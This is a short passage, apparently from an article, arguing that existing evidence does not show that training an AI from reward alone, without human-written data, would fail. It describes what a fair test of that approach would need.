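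They also don't show that reward alone would fail. Human writing is plentiful and gives a model a large head start, so a company that wants a useful product has little reason to train without it. A fair test would give an agent comparable computing power and a rich environment but no human data, as Ineffable Intelligence plans to do.
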